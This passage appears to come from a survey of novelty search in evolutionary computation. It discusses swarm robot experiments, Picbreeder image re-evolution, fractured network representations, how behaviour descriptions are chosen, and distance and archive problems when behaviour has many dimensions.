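In the first task, seven robots have to gather in one cluster in an arena three metres square. They start at least 50 centimetres apart, too far to sense one another, because their sensors reach only 25 centimetres. The objective is how close the robots are to their common centre at the end. For novelty search, the researchers recorded the robots' average distance to that centre, the number of clusters, or both, every five seconds.

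This objective was not deceptive, since all but one of the goal-directed runs reached high scores. Novelty search using both measures did about as well as goal-directed search, and their best scores did not differ significantly. Novelty search using only the number of clusters did significantly worse. But all three versions of novelty search were ahead between roughly the 5th and 40th generations. Goal-directed search was still producing robots that stood still or moved at random then, because robots that stay put avoid drifting farther apart.

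The two searches also found different ways of gathering. In goal-directed search, the robots typically circled the arena and formed a cluster when they met. Novelty search often produced robots that first drove to the walls and then used the walls to find one another. Going to the walls usually spreads the robots out, which lowers the objective score at first. Gomes and colleagues knew of no earlier swarm that had evolved this strategy, although cockroaches use something like it. A second strategy doesn't help someone who needs only a high score, but it could help someone who wants an alternative when the usual one won't work in a particular building.

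In the second task, five robots share a charging station that has room for one. A robot starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses at least five per second, so without recharging it runs out after 200 seconds at most, and the simulation lasts 250. The objective is

score = 0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy level)

The second term is there because almost no random controller keeps even one robot alive to the end, so nearly all of them would score zero without it.

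Goal-directed search came close to the maximum in ten runs and found no workable controller in another ten. Some runs settled on robots that barely moved, which saves energy and raises the score slightly but makes the robots less likely to find the station. In others, the first robot to find the station stayed there while the rest ran out of energy. Random selection never scored above 0.2.

Novelty search consistently kept four or five of the robots alive and scored significantly higher than goal-directed search. But the behaviour description that produced these results consisted of the number of survivors and their average energy, which are nearly the same two quantities that make up the objective. The experimenters did not reward the search for increasing these quantities, but they still chose them as the ones it should vary.

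When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station to the description, scores fell significantly. Novelty search then found many combinations of speed and distance, but in almost all of them no more than one robot survived. Combining two measures had done no harm in the clustering task. They explain that those two measures are closely related, since a swarm in many clusters is also spread out, so combining them added few new possibilities.

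### What separates the wins from the losses

Novelty search clearly beat goal-directed search only where goal-directed search kept getting stuck. Where the objective led fairly smoothly to the goal, as in the clustering task, novelty search at best matched goal-directed search. That is a respectable result for a search without a goal, but it gives no reason to prefer novelty search if only a high score matters.

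The other condition is that the search runs out of easy ways to be different before it ends, and that solving the task is one of the ways left. In the closed mazes, robots soon use up the places near the start. In the charging task, once the search has found many ways for all the robots to die, the new behaviours left to find are those that keep some alive. The easy novelties lasted much longer in the open maze and in the charging task with extra measures. This condition also explains why novelty search can produce a good walker. A robot that falls over can end up only in a small area around the start, so robots reach more new places by getting farther.

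Novelty search is less suited to tasks that require fine adjustment. Lehman and Stanley point out that it does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, unless better performance happens to count as new behaviour. They suggest passing its most promising results to a goal-directed search.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether these conditions hold for a new task, but a few short trial runs can help. If goal-directed runs keep stopping at the same mediocre score, or do no better than random selection, the objective is probably a poor guide and novelty search is worth trying. If novelty search then keeps finding new behaviours while its best objective score stays flat, the behaviour space is probably too large or the behaviour description includes the wrong things. It's best to save the top-scoring candidate throughout the run, because novelty search may discard it.

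The published wins do not show how often novelty search would win on an ordinary problem, because researchers chose or built many of the test tasks to be deceptive. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. Recent work that aims to solve a task keeps the objective. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, for example, handles deceptive objectives by combining novelty with the objective score.

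### Breeding the same pictures again

The Picbreeder experiment avoids one weakness of the mazes, because nobody designed the pictures to mislead a search. Woolley and Stanley took six pictures that people had already bred with NEAT and made them targets for the same algorithm. If it failed to find them again, the reason could not be that it was incapable of producing them.

The new objective compared each candidate with the target on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels. It used the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For each of these features,

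difference = 1 − e^(−5 × |candidate − target|)

and the score for the whole picture was

score = 1 − (average difference)²

A run succeeded if the score rose above 0.75, which means an average difference below 0.5. Woolley and Stanley checked by eye that pictures above this threshold were reasonable matches.

In the table, a network's size is the number of its functions (the units that compute) and connections between them. The figures for the new runs are averages over the successful ones.

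| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations, original | Generations, new runs | Functions and connections, original | Functions and connections, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none succeeded | 9 and 12 | none succeeded |
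| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none succeeded | 25 and 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none succeeded | 23 and 57 | none succeeded |

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by looking at how the eye first came about. For about seven generations, the pictures that led to it looked nothing like an eye. A more accurate comparison with the target would have penalised those pictures more, so in their view no improvement to the scoring could have helped. In the one successful new run, the intermediate pictures did resemble the eye, and the run took 4,840 generations instead of 12.

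They also checked that the score works. For the simple picture, they gave the algorithm a network with the right structure and let it adjust only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average, so scoring by likeness to the target worked well enough when only fine adjustments remained.

The most puzzling failure is the warp. Its original network is smaller than the eye's, and it appeared after only five generations. Picbreeder showed 15 pictures at a time, so someone could have found it after looking at about 75. Each new run tried up to 4.5 million pictures, and none came close enough. This fits the argument that similarity to the target can be a bad guide even to a simple result, but it fits less well with the idea that the search gets harder as the target gets more complex.

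Although these searches failed, a different method that aims at the skull can reach it. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to produce a skull that looked identical to the original. Gradient descent calculates how to change every weight to reduce the error, whereas NEAT has to try random mutations and see which ones help. The researchers did have to rearrange the Picbreeder network into regular layers first, because gradient descent also failed on the original arrangement. So Woolley and Stanley's result concerns how well likeness to the target guides NEAT in particular.

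### Does aiming at a target make networks larger?

Even when the new runs succeeded, their networks were much larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley argue that an objective leads to piecemeal solutions. Each small addition that makes part of the picture look more like the target raises the score, so the network accumulates small fixes and never develops a simple overall structure.

Their own figures suggest another explanation. The final networks they list from ten runs for each target, successful or not, have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, while the originals have between 5 and 75. For the skull and the butterfly, the new networks had at most about half as many connections as the originals. The algorithm's settings seem to have produced networks of roughly the same size after thousands of generations, which is large for a simple picture and small for a complicated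 one. The comparison is especially unequal for the simple picture, because Picbreeder's networks start with five connections.

The robot experiments have a related problem. In the medium maze, successful networks from novelty search had 24.6 connections on average, and those from goal-directed search had 66.7. But goal-directed search also took three times as long, and NEAT's networks tend to grow over time. In the clustering task, Gomes and colleagues compared the smallest networks that reached the same score. Those from novelty search were slightly smaller at every score and appeared earlier. At a score of 0.80, for example, they had 77.3 functions and connections in total after 41 generations, compared with 80.9 after 55 generations for goal-directed search.

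The walking robots are harder to explain this way. Their best networks averaged 87.5 connections with novelty search and 272.9 with goal-directed search. The objective may well have favoured larger networks, although Lehman and Stanley do not report how old each network was. To separate the effects, researchers could compare networks after the same number of generations, and include random selection to measure how much networks grow without guidance.

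### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues looked at how the networks are organised instead of counting their parts. They call a representation fractured if the network handles a single idea in several disconnected places, and entangled if features that should be independent affect one another. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which the network handles each idea once and keeps independent features separate. For example, a program is fractured if ten files each contain a slightly different copy of the code that calculates a price, and unified if they all use the same code.

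The skull makes such differences visible. The network draws the picture pixel by pixel, so every unit inside it also produces a value for every pixel. The researchers could plot those values to show what each unit computes as a separate picture.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists up to the finished skull, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only in the final picture, after 12 layers of patterns that mostly look unrelated to a skull. This network draws the same picture, but little in it could be reused to draw a different skull.

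Kumar and colleagues checked whether this contrast might be misleading. They also found it in two other Picbreeder images and with a more standard type of unit. It persisted when they changed many weights at once in random directions, so it did not depend on which single weights they chose to show.

It is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the missing objective, because the way NEAT grows its networks could also explain it. When NEAT adds a unit after one that already produces a symmetrical pattern, the new unit can inherit the symmetry. Gradient descent instead started with random weights in a full-size network, where no unit had a symmetrical pattern to pass on.

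The networks from Woolley and Stanley's new runs could help answer this. Those runs used the same growing algorithm as the originals, but with a target. If the new networks' units were as disorganised as those of the network from gradient descent, growth alone could not explain the order in the Picbreeder skull. Orderly units would suggest that the objective was probably not the cause of the disorder in the gradient descent network.

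Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3, from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. They acknowledge that such signs can become subtle or vanish in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain underneath. GPT-3 was trained conventionally, and no comparable language model has come from a search without an objective, so this example cannot show that such a search would do better.

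### People chose the pictures

The greatest difficulty in applying the Picbreeder results to novelty search is that people selected the parents. Picking one picture out of 15 provides about as much information as answering four yes-or-no questions, which adds up to nearly 290 answers over the skull's 74 generations. The visitors weren't answering questions about a skull, but according to Woolley and Stanley, they rewarded regularities and structures that meant something to them.

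That could account for the orderly networks. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, so they probably kept networks that produced symmetry and rejected those in which a mutation had destroyed it. Over many generations, these choices would favour networks in which symmetry is hard to break. A novelty score based on pixels would not favour symmetry. Kumar and colleagues note that the vast majority of possible pictures are "uninterpretable blobs", and a new blob can score as high for novelty as the first face if novelty is measured by the distance between pixels.

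An observation by Woolley and Stanley partly separates the effect of taste from the effect of having no target. Visitors who came to Picbreeder to breed a particular thing, such as a butterfly, often found it frustrating. Beginners with no fixed expectation frequently found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations, often starting from someone else's. Both groups had human taste to guide them, so the difference suggests that a fixed target does harm. However, the first group also had a much harder task, because only a butterfly would satisfy someone who wanted one, while thousands of different pictures could count as appealing.

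Woolley and Stanley accept this difference but argue that a search can succeed without being able to produce a particular result on demand. They credit Picbreeder with continuing to produce interesting pictures, including a car, a dolphin, an apple and a penguin. It is fair to judge a search without an objective by whether it keeps producing interesting results, but someone has to decide what is interesting. On Picbreeder, the people who decided were also steering the search.

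Picbreeder is therefore stronger evidence for giving up a fixed final target than for giving up judgement along the way. It lacks the kind of comparison that made the maze results so informative. That would require running Picbreeder's algorithm with parents chosen at random, and again with parents chosen by a novelty score, then asking people who had not taken part how many of the pictures they recognise or would want to keep.

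## Choosing what counts as a different behaviour

Novelty search can reward only differences that appear in the behaviour description. If the description is a maze robot's final position, driving straight there and exploring half the maze first count as the same behaviour. If the description is the whole route, they count as two behaviours, and the search will spend time on both.

The experimenter has to choose how to describe behaviour before the search starts. Any function that turns a candidate into a list of numbers is allowed, but *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) notes that people usually design it to fit the objective or some idea of what is interesting. Woolley and Stanley, in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, call this choice the most challenging aspect of novelty search. If writing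 a good description requires knowing what matters for the task, novelty search may still depend on the objective indirectly.

### Changing the description in the hard maze

Novelty search solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze in nearly every run using only final positions to describe behaviour. They then tried three kinds of change to this description in the same maze.

Lehman and Stanley lengthened the description of behaviour from two numbers to as many as 400 by recording the robot's position at up to 200 evenly spaced moments. The search still reached the goal consistently, with no significant loss of performance, even though the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the length of the description and the search might have kept finding new routes to the same few places. They attribute this result to NEAT starting with small networks, because aimless, irregular wandering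 generally requires a large network.

They made the description coarser by laying a grid over the maze and giving every robot in the same square the same description. They tried 24 grids, from two squares along each side to about 17 million, with 40 runs for each, and restarted any run that had not reached the goal after 500,000 evaluations. Only four of the 960 runs needed a restart. Performance suffered noticeably only on the two coarsest grids. The four-by-four grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours, did worst, taking 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as exact positions. The search has nothing to guide it within a square, but selection favours a robot as soon as it reaches a new one. Squares that are far apart also have very different descriptions, even on a coarse grid.

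The last change was to use the objective score as the description, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. A robot in a dead end and one on the open route then get the same description if they are equally far from the goal, so finding the first can keep the second from counting as new. This was still better than the four successes that Lehman and Stanley report for goal-directed search in this comparison, but the evidence for a difference is weak. They report p < 0.05 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

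The objective score can take far more than 16 values, yet the grid with 16 squares did much better. So which robots a description treats as alike matters more than how much information it contains. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is harmful when it hides stepping stones, and that differences unrelated to the objective are probably best ignored. This is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because they don't define a stepping stone precisely, and an experimenter needs to know something about the route to the goal to tell which differences are unrelated to it.

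### Grouping candidates by their potential

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) offer a more exact definition. Lehman and Stanley had argued that novelty search is feasible because many genotypes lead to the same behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson reply that this helps only if those genotypes are similar in what their descendants can become. They measure this with descendant fitness probability, the chance that a candidate will have a descendant with a particular objective score after a particular number of generations.

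The calculation has two parts. Let P(z → y) be the probability that mutating genotype z produces genotype y. The probability that x has y as its descendant after n generations is

Gₙ(x, y) = Σ Gₙ₋₁(x, z) × P(z → y), summed over all genotypes z

where G₀(x, y) is 1 if x and y are the same genotype and 0 otherwise. The descendant fitness probability for a score f is then

Dₙ(x, f) = Σ Gₙ(x, y), summed over all genotypes y that score f

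Two candidates have the same potential if D is the same for both at every score and number of generations. The definition leaves out selection and the mixing of two parents' genes, because these would make a candidate's potential depend on the rest of the population.

Kistemaker and Whiteson illustrate this with 16 genotypes arranged in a four-by-four grid, from (0,0) to (3,3). The best genotype is (3,3), and each of the others scores 6 minus its distance from (3,3) in horizontal and vertical steps. Each offspring is equally likely to be a copy of its parent or any one of the genotypes next to it. If "next to" means sharing a side, the offspring of (3,0) score 2, 3 or 4, each with a probability of one third. The offspring of (0,3) have the same probabilities, and because the grid is symmetrical, the probabilities also match in all later generations. By contrast, half the offspring of (1,0)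 score 2, while no offspring of (0,0) scores more than 1.

Two genotypes can have the same or different descriptions, and the same or different potential. The table lists the four combinations, with examples from a grid where some genotypes share a description.

| Relation | Same description? | Same potential? | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | no | no | (1,0) and (2,0) | The search can tell apart candidates with different prospects |
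| Overdiscrimination | no | yes | (3,0) and (0,3) | The search explores equivalent prospects twice |
| Weak aliasing | yes | yes | (0,1) and (1,0) | The search avoids the repetition |
| Strong aliasing | yes | no | (0,0) and (1,0) | The search may overlook the better candidate |

They derive two predictions from this. Merging candidates with exactly the same potential should reduce the computation the search needs. Merging candidates with different potential can reduce it only if the difference is small and the old description had placed the candidates far apart. If they were already close together, the search was unlikely to explore both, so merging them saves little computation.

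This measure is meant to explain why some descriptions work better than others, but nobody can use it to design a description for a real task. Computing it is infeasible for any problem of interest, and anyone who could compute it would already know the score of every genotype and have no need to search.

### Testing the idea on a grid

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the predictions on an artificial problem simple enough for potential to be known. Each genotype consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid. All four started in one corner, and each mutation could move a point by up to three squares along each axis. The task was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the positions of the other three did not matter. They ran each version 70 times and counted a run as a failure if it had not succeeded after two million evaluations.

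When the description contained only the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. When two of the irrelevant points were added, 21 of the 70 runs failed, and with all three, 29 failed. A search that rewards every difference mostly explores differences irrelevant to the task.

They then took the description with one point and merged each square with its mirror image across the diagonal from the start to the goal. By symmetry, both squares in a pair have the same potential. The average number of evaluations needed fell from 63,440 to 27,427.

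The smaller behaviour space alone might have explained this, so they also folded the grid along the other diagonal. That produces the same number of distinct descriptions but merges squares with different potential. Only six of the 70 runs succeeded. This is a good control but an extreme one, because it gives the goal the same description as the starting corner. Once a point has passed the middle, each further step towards the goal gets the same description as a step back towards the start, where the search has already been.

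The evidence about milder mismatches is weaker. In another test, the genotype was three points on a ten-by-ten grid, all of which had to reach the far corner, and a wall made the two halves of the grid unequal. Merging mirror-image squares where the wall made little difference to their potential cut the search effort by more than half. Merging them where it made more difference raised the effort slightly, but the increase was not significant. The test therefore confirms that merging squares with similar potential helps, but not that merging squares with moderately different potential does harm. Kistemaker and Whiteson nonetheless treat it as confirmation that similar potential matters.

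They also merged neighbouring squares into larger blocks, much as Lehman and Stanley had done in the maze. As predicted, this never made the search faster, and it slowed the search once the blocks were wider than a mutation could reach. The search is random inside a block, and small mutations rarely move a point out of a large one. When mutations could move a point up to three squares, search time jumped between block widths of two and five squares. With moves of up to six squares, it jumped between widths of five and ten, and with moves of up to 12, between ten and 20.

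This probably explains why the maze search slowed down only on the coarsest grids. An experimenter who wants to round off a description can use a short trial run to measure how far offspring typically land from their parents in behaviour space. The cells should be smaller than that distance.

### Why 400 numbers did no harm

The failures caused by irrelevant points seem to contradict Lehman and Stanley's result with 400 numbers. Kistemaker and Whiteson attribute the difference to the fact that the points on their grid moved independently, whereas a robot's successive positions in a maze depend on one another. If a robot's position halfway through the run largely determines where it will finish, recording both adds little. Robots that finish close together would then also have taken similar routes, so the long description would separate few robots that the short one had grouped together.

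To test this, they compared the final position alone with eight positions, recorded every 50 steps of a 400-step trial. They used NEAT in three mazes, with 70 runs of up to 200,000 evaluations for each description. They could not calculate the potential of a neural network, so they assumed that robots with similar final positions have similar potential. They measured how much the extra positions added by averaging the correlations between the last position and each of the first seven.

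The correlation was high in the hard maze, where the two descriptions performed about equally well, and lower in the medium maze, where the final position alone did better. So the 400-number result may be due more to the shape of the hard maze than to any general tolerance of long descriptions in novelty search. These experiments don't rule out Lehman and Stanley's explanation that NEAT's small starting networks protect the search. Repeating the comparison with fixed networks of various sizes would help separate the two explanations.

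The star maze, which has many narrow corridors, was an exception to Kistemaker and Whiteson's prediction that they call "intriguing and puzzling". The correlation there was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, so the final position alone should have done better than the eight positions. Instead, it needed substantially more evaluations. Results in several other mazes they tried matched the prediction.

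The researchers looked at the robots' routes and found that many robots got stuck in the corridors, so robots with quite different routes had nearly the same final position. The researchers suggest that the whole route may affect what a robot's offspring can do, in which case the final position is a poor indicator of potential in this maze. If so, the result would not contradict the theory, because the theory's conditions would not have been met. But they reached this explanation only after seeing the result. Without a way to measure potential in a real maze, an experimenter cannot tell beforehand whether a new maze will give results like those from the medium maze or the star maze.

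### Does the description hide an objective?

Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that a good behaviour description groups candidates by their potential, which is defined by the objective score. Choosing a description with confidence therefore requires reasoning about what leads to the goal, and they think finding a good one "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself". They find it ironic that a method that tries to do without the objective depends on prior knowledge tied to it.

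Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", just as an objective function must. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) raise the related objection that what the search explores, how diverse its results are and how well they perform then all depend on the beliefs of the person who wrote the description of behaviour. A success is weak evidence about the algorithm if nobody can separate its contribution from that person's.

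Published descriptions give this complaint some support. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) lists those used in earlier robot studies. One, for a robot that had to visit lights in sequence, recorded which of seven light switches the robot had activated. Another, for a robot that had to collect balls, recorded where the balls ended up. Such descriptions come close to listing the task's milestones, even though reaching them is not set as an objective. Others are less closely related to the goal. One study of simulated creatures used only their height, mass and number of joints.

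Kistemaker and Whiteson give the best reply in their own introduction, which is that the experimenter has to know which features affect the score, but not how they affect it. Someone can know that location matters in a maze without knowing which locations lead to the goal. Fixing a misleading objective by rewarding intermediate steps would also require knowing which locations are better than others.

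Moving the goal shows that this distinction is real. If the goal moves to another corner, an experimenter who uses distance to the goal has to write a new objective function, while one who uses final position only has to change the check for success. Final position works as a description for every possible goal in the maze, so it cannot contain much information about any particular one.

Knowing what the objective measures and which features affect the score is not always enough to choose the best description of behaviour. In the charging task, a robot's speed and its distance from the station clearly affect survival, yet adding them to the description made pure novelty search do much worse. In the star maze, the score depends only on the final position, yet the search did better when the description also included earlier positions.

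The claim that finding a description may be as hard as solving the problem seems too strong for many tasks. In the hard maze, 22 of the 24 grids performed about as well as exact positions, and so did descriptions with up to 400 numbers. Lehman and Stanley only needed to avoid a few bad choices, such as merging all robots at the same distance from the goal, rather than group robots precisely by potential. It is unknown how much room for error other tasks allow, and the grid experiments suggest that there can be little when a description includes several independent features irrelevant to the task.

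An experimenter can also use the objective without noticing. Someone who tries five behaviour descriptions and keeps the one that leads the search to the goal has selected for the goal outside the algorithm. A fair comparison would count the evaluations spent on the four rejected descriptions and give goal-directed search as many attempts at improving its objective function.

A hand-made description of behaviour usually contains some knowledge about the task, because its designer chooses which dimensions are relevant, though not which direction along them is better. This is much less than an objective function provides, but when novelty search solves a maze, part of the credit still belongs to the person who chose to compare behaviours by location.

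### Descriptions that fit any task

One way to avoid having people choose the features is to use a description that requires no knowledge of the task. Every robot has sensors and motors, so a program can record their values throughout a run and compare the records. Stéphane Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret explored this in *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* (2010). Their most successful version turns each value into a 0 or a 1 and counts the places where two robots' records differ (the Hamming distance).

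In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) report that a generic distance did better than a measure designed for the task in an earlier test on a ball-collecting robot with nine sensors and three motor outputs. After that test, Mouret and Doncieux compared the main ways of encouraging diversity on three tasks and with two kinds of genotype in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (2012), and found that the generic distance was at least as efficient as the task-specific ones.

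For games, the record can consist of actions alone. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) describes a player of Atari games by its sequence of button presses. It compares two players by edit distance, which is based on the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The same description works for every Atari game, whereas a list of positions would have to be redesigned for each.

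Swarms are harder, because the record grows with every robot and it shouldn't matter which robot does what. Gomes and Christensen tested two solutions. One averages the readings over the whole swarm within each of several time windows. The other sorts each reading into low, medium or high, treats each combination of readings as a state, and adds up how much time the robots spend in each state. The distance between two swarms is then

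distance = (sum of the differences in time over all states) / (total time in both records)

Suppose the robots in one swarm spend 60% of their time in state A and 40% in state B, while those in another spend 20% in A and 80% in C. The differences are 40, 40 and 80, which add up to 160 out of a possible 200, so the distance is 0.8. If the swarms have no states in common, the distance is always 1, however similar those states are. In the experiments, as the robots' behaviour grew more complex, the number of states they visited rose but the number they shared did not, so the distance became less useful for telling similar behaviours from different ones.

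Gomes and Christensen ran each method ten times on the clustering task and on the charging task, this time with three robots. In the clustering task, only the state-count measure was significantly worse than a hand-made description. In the charging task, the hand-made description did best, but averages over 50 short windows were not significantly worse. Every version that used novelty beat goal-directed search. With ten runs per method, though, a test could easily miss a moderate difference. Averaging can also misrepresent a swarm whose robots behave differently from each other, although these tasks did not expose that problem. If half the robots guard the station while the others explore, the average does not match the behaviour of either group.

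These results are weaker support for undirected search than they seem, because the searches also used the objective score. Gomes and Christensen gave novelty 70% of the weight and the objective 30%. Mouret and Doncieux found that the most efficient methods in their comparison treated diversity as a second objective alongside the task. An objective score can steer a search away from the many differences in a generic record that don't lead to useful behaviours. These experiments don't show whether novelty alone would do well with the same records.

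Gomes and colleagues point out that generic measures of behaviour have only a weak connection to the task, so the behaviour space is usually very large. Two robots that stand in the same corner and twitch their motors in different rhythms can be as far apart in that space as two robots that visit different rooms. Generic records are also mostly unintelligible to people. A plot of final positions shows where a search has been, but nobody can tell from thousands of sensor values whether it has found anything useful.

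### Generality still requires choices

Raisbeck and colleagues look for the most general description possible. Their "primitive behaviour" is the list of actions that an agent would take in each of a chosen set of situations, and the distance between agents a and b is

d(a, b) = Σ wₛ × (difference between the actions of a and b in situation s)

where wₛ is the weight given to situation s. They argue that, with a suitable set of situations, this description determines every other description that depends only on how the agent and its environment interact. But they concede that someone still has to choose the situations and the weights. Including every situation doesn't solve this either, since two agents could then count as different because of how they would act in a situation that neither ever meets.

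Describing behaviour by a recording of sensors and motors involves a similar choice, because someone decided which sensors the robot should have. Giving it a sensor for the charging station, for example, builds in some knowledge of the task. A generic description like this means the experimenter doesn't have to pick features for the search, but the choice of sensors still affects which behaviours count as different.

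Gomes, Mariano and Christensen propose a compromise in which the experimenter lists the things in the environment, such as robots, walls and a charging station, and the properties of each that can change. A program then uses fixed rules to derive features from this list, including the size of each group, the average state of its members, how spread out they are and how far the groups are from one another. It takes each feature's average over the run and its final value, and adds the length of the run. This produced 21 numbers for the charging task, 21 for a task in which robots must escape through a gate that closes shortly after the first robot passes, and 27 for a task in which three robots hunt another.

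In an optional step, the program gives each feature a weight:

weight = 0.25 + (mutual information between the feature and the objective score)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Features that help to predict the score therefore count for more, and the constant ensures that none drops out. This explicitly brings the objective back into the description of behaviour. It also shows how closely people's choices follow the objective, because in all three tasks several of the features with the highest weights matched ones that experimenters had already picked by hand.

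Over 20 runs per method, all the versions that used novelty scored significantly higher than goal-directed search. The hand-made descriptions did slightly better than the weighted automatic ones in two of the three tasks, but Gomes and colleagues saw no clear difference when they watched the best robots. More surprisingly, the unweighted descriptions were nearly as good as the handful of features chosen by experts, even though they used dozens of features chosen by rule, with no information about which mattered. They were significantly worse than the weighted descriptions only in the charging task.

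This counts against the view that a good description has to be tailored closely to the objective. However, selection in these experiments also used the objective score, which could have made up for a poor description. In a plot of the behaviours explored in the charging task, the unweighted version covered the space most evenly and reached into a region that the other methods had left largely unexplored, while the weighted version searched more near high scores. The better choice depends on whether the experimenter wants one good controller or a broad repertoire.

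Other researchers have a program learn the description from data, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021). In the maze experiments in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016), learned descriptions outperformed both hand-made and generic ones.

An experimenter may not have to choose a single description of behaviour. Doncieux and Mouret (2013) found in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* that using several measures of similarity in a single run improved performance. Switching between them during the run worked better than averaging them and took less computation. A stepping stone that doesn't count as new under one description may do so under another, so the search has more than one chance to keep it.

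## Measuring novelty when behaviour has many dimensions

Two numbers can record where a maze robot stops, but recording its sensor readings or its whole route can take hundreds. Each number, or feature, adds a dimension to behaviour space. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux noted in *BR-NS* (2021) that most novelty searches had used fewer than eight. With many more, the distances between behaviours become more alike, which makes the novelty score less informative. An archive of any practical size also leaves larger gaps between its entries. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

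### Distances even out

Suppose every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. For a single feature, the squared difference between two candidates averages 1/6, with a standard deviation 1.18 times as large as that average. The squared distance adds up d such differences. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d, because large and small differences partly cancel out. So

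relative spread = standard deviation / average ≈ 1.18 / √d

The spread is 84% with two features, 21% with 32 and 6% with 400.

In an archive of 1,000 such behaviours with two features each, a new candidate's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.02 away and the farthest entry about 1. With 400 features, the nearest is about 7.4 away and the farthest about 8.9, so the behaviours are all roughly equally far from one another.

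It isn't clear how much harm this does, because novelty search often uses only the ranking of the scores, and 7.5 still ranks above 7.4. Small differences are a problem when they reflect irrelevant features. If only two of 400 independent features are relevant, the other 398 account for 99.5% of the variance in squared distance, and the ranking is mostly noise. Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid experiments had already shown that even a few irrelevant features can slow a search badly.

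One possible remedy is a different distance formula. "Fractional" distances raise each difference to a power below 1 instead of squaring it, which in theory separates near points from distant ones more clearly. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, tried a power of 0.5 with up to 1,000 features and found no significant difference in how well the resulting robots coped with changed conditions. The test is indirect, because their program used distance to sort candidates into cells, not to compute novelty scores. Salehi and colleagues left experiments on the question for later work.

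### Archives thin out

An archive of fixed size has larger gaps when behaviour has more dimensions. An evenly divided grid of 10,000 cells has 100 divisions per axis in two dimensions, 10 in four, about three in eight and fewer than two in 16. An archive stored as a list of points has the same problem. In 16 dimensions there are 65,536 combinations of "low" and "high" values, so 10,000 entries cannot include an example of each.

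Adding memory soon stops helping as the number of dimensions grows. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a grid with 50 dimensions and only two divisions in each. It has 1.13 × 10¹⁵ cells, and even an empty table would take four petabytes.

Vassiliades and colleagues fixed the number of cells instead. Their program draws a large sample of possible behaviours, groups them into clusters and makes one cell around the centre of each cluster. They compared this with MAP-Elites, which uses an ordinary grid, on a robot in a maze, whose behaviour was described by one to 500 positions along its route. They ran each version 30 times, with 200,000 evaluations per run.

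| Numbers in the description | Cells in the grid | Share of grid filled | Share of 5,000 fixed cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | too many to store | – | 38% |
| 250 | too many to store | – | 36% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | – | 36% |

The search filled about 3,600 grid cells in two dimensions and about 5,200 in 20, so it still found many different behaviours. The percentage of cells filled fell sharply because the total number of cells grew much faster.

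The fixed cells worked well because the sampled routes were realistic. The robot can move only two units per time step along each axis, and the program sampled only routes within this limit. Cells centred on routes that jump across the arena would have stayed empty. Vassiliades and colleagues call this sampling a key factor in reaching 1,000 dimensions. Such sampling requires knowing roughly which behaviours are possible, which is much harder when the description comes from a general-purpose image network. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a network that produces 2,560 numbers, and notes that it is difficult to predict how much of such a space a system can reach, and therefore how many cells to provide.

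### Related features soften both problems

The formula for the spread of distances assumed that features vary independently, which a robot's successive positions do not. If r is the correlation between any two features' squared differences, the relative spread becomes

relative spread ≈ 1.18 × √(r + (1 − r)/d)

With 400 features and r = 0.25, the figure is 59% instead of 6%. In the extreme case, where the 400 numbers are just 200 copies of a robot's two coordinates, it is 84%, the same as in two dimensions. The archive also works better, because all the reachable behaviours then lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the 400-dimensional space. Ten thousand entries can cover that surface as finely as they would cover an ordinary two-dimensional space. This fits Kistemaker and Whiteson's explanation of why the 400-number description did no harm in the hard maze.

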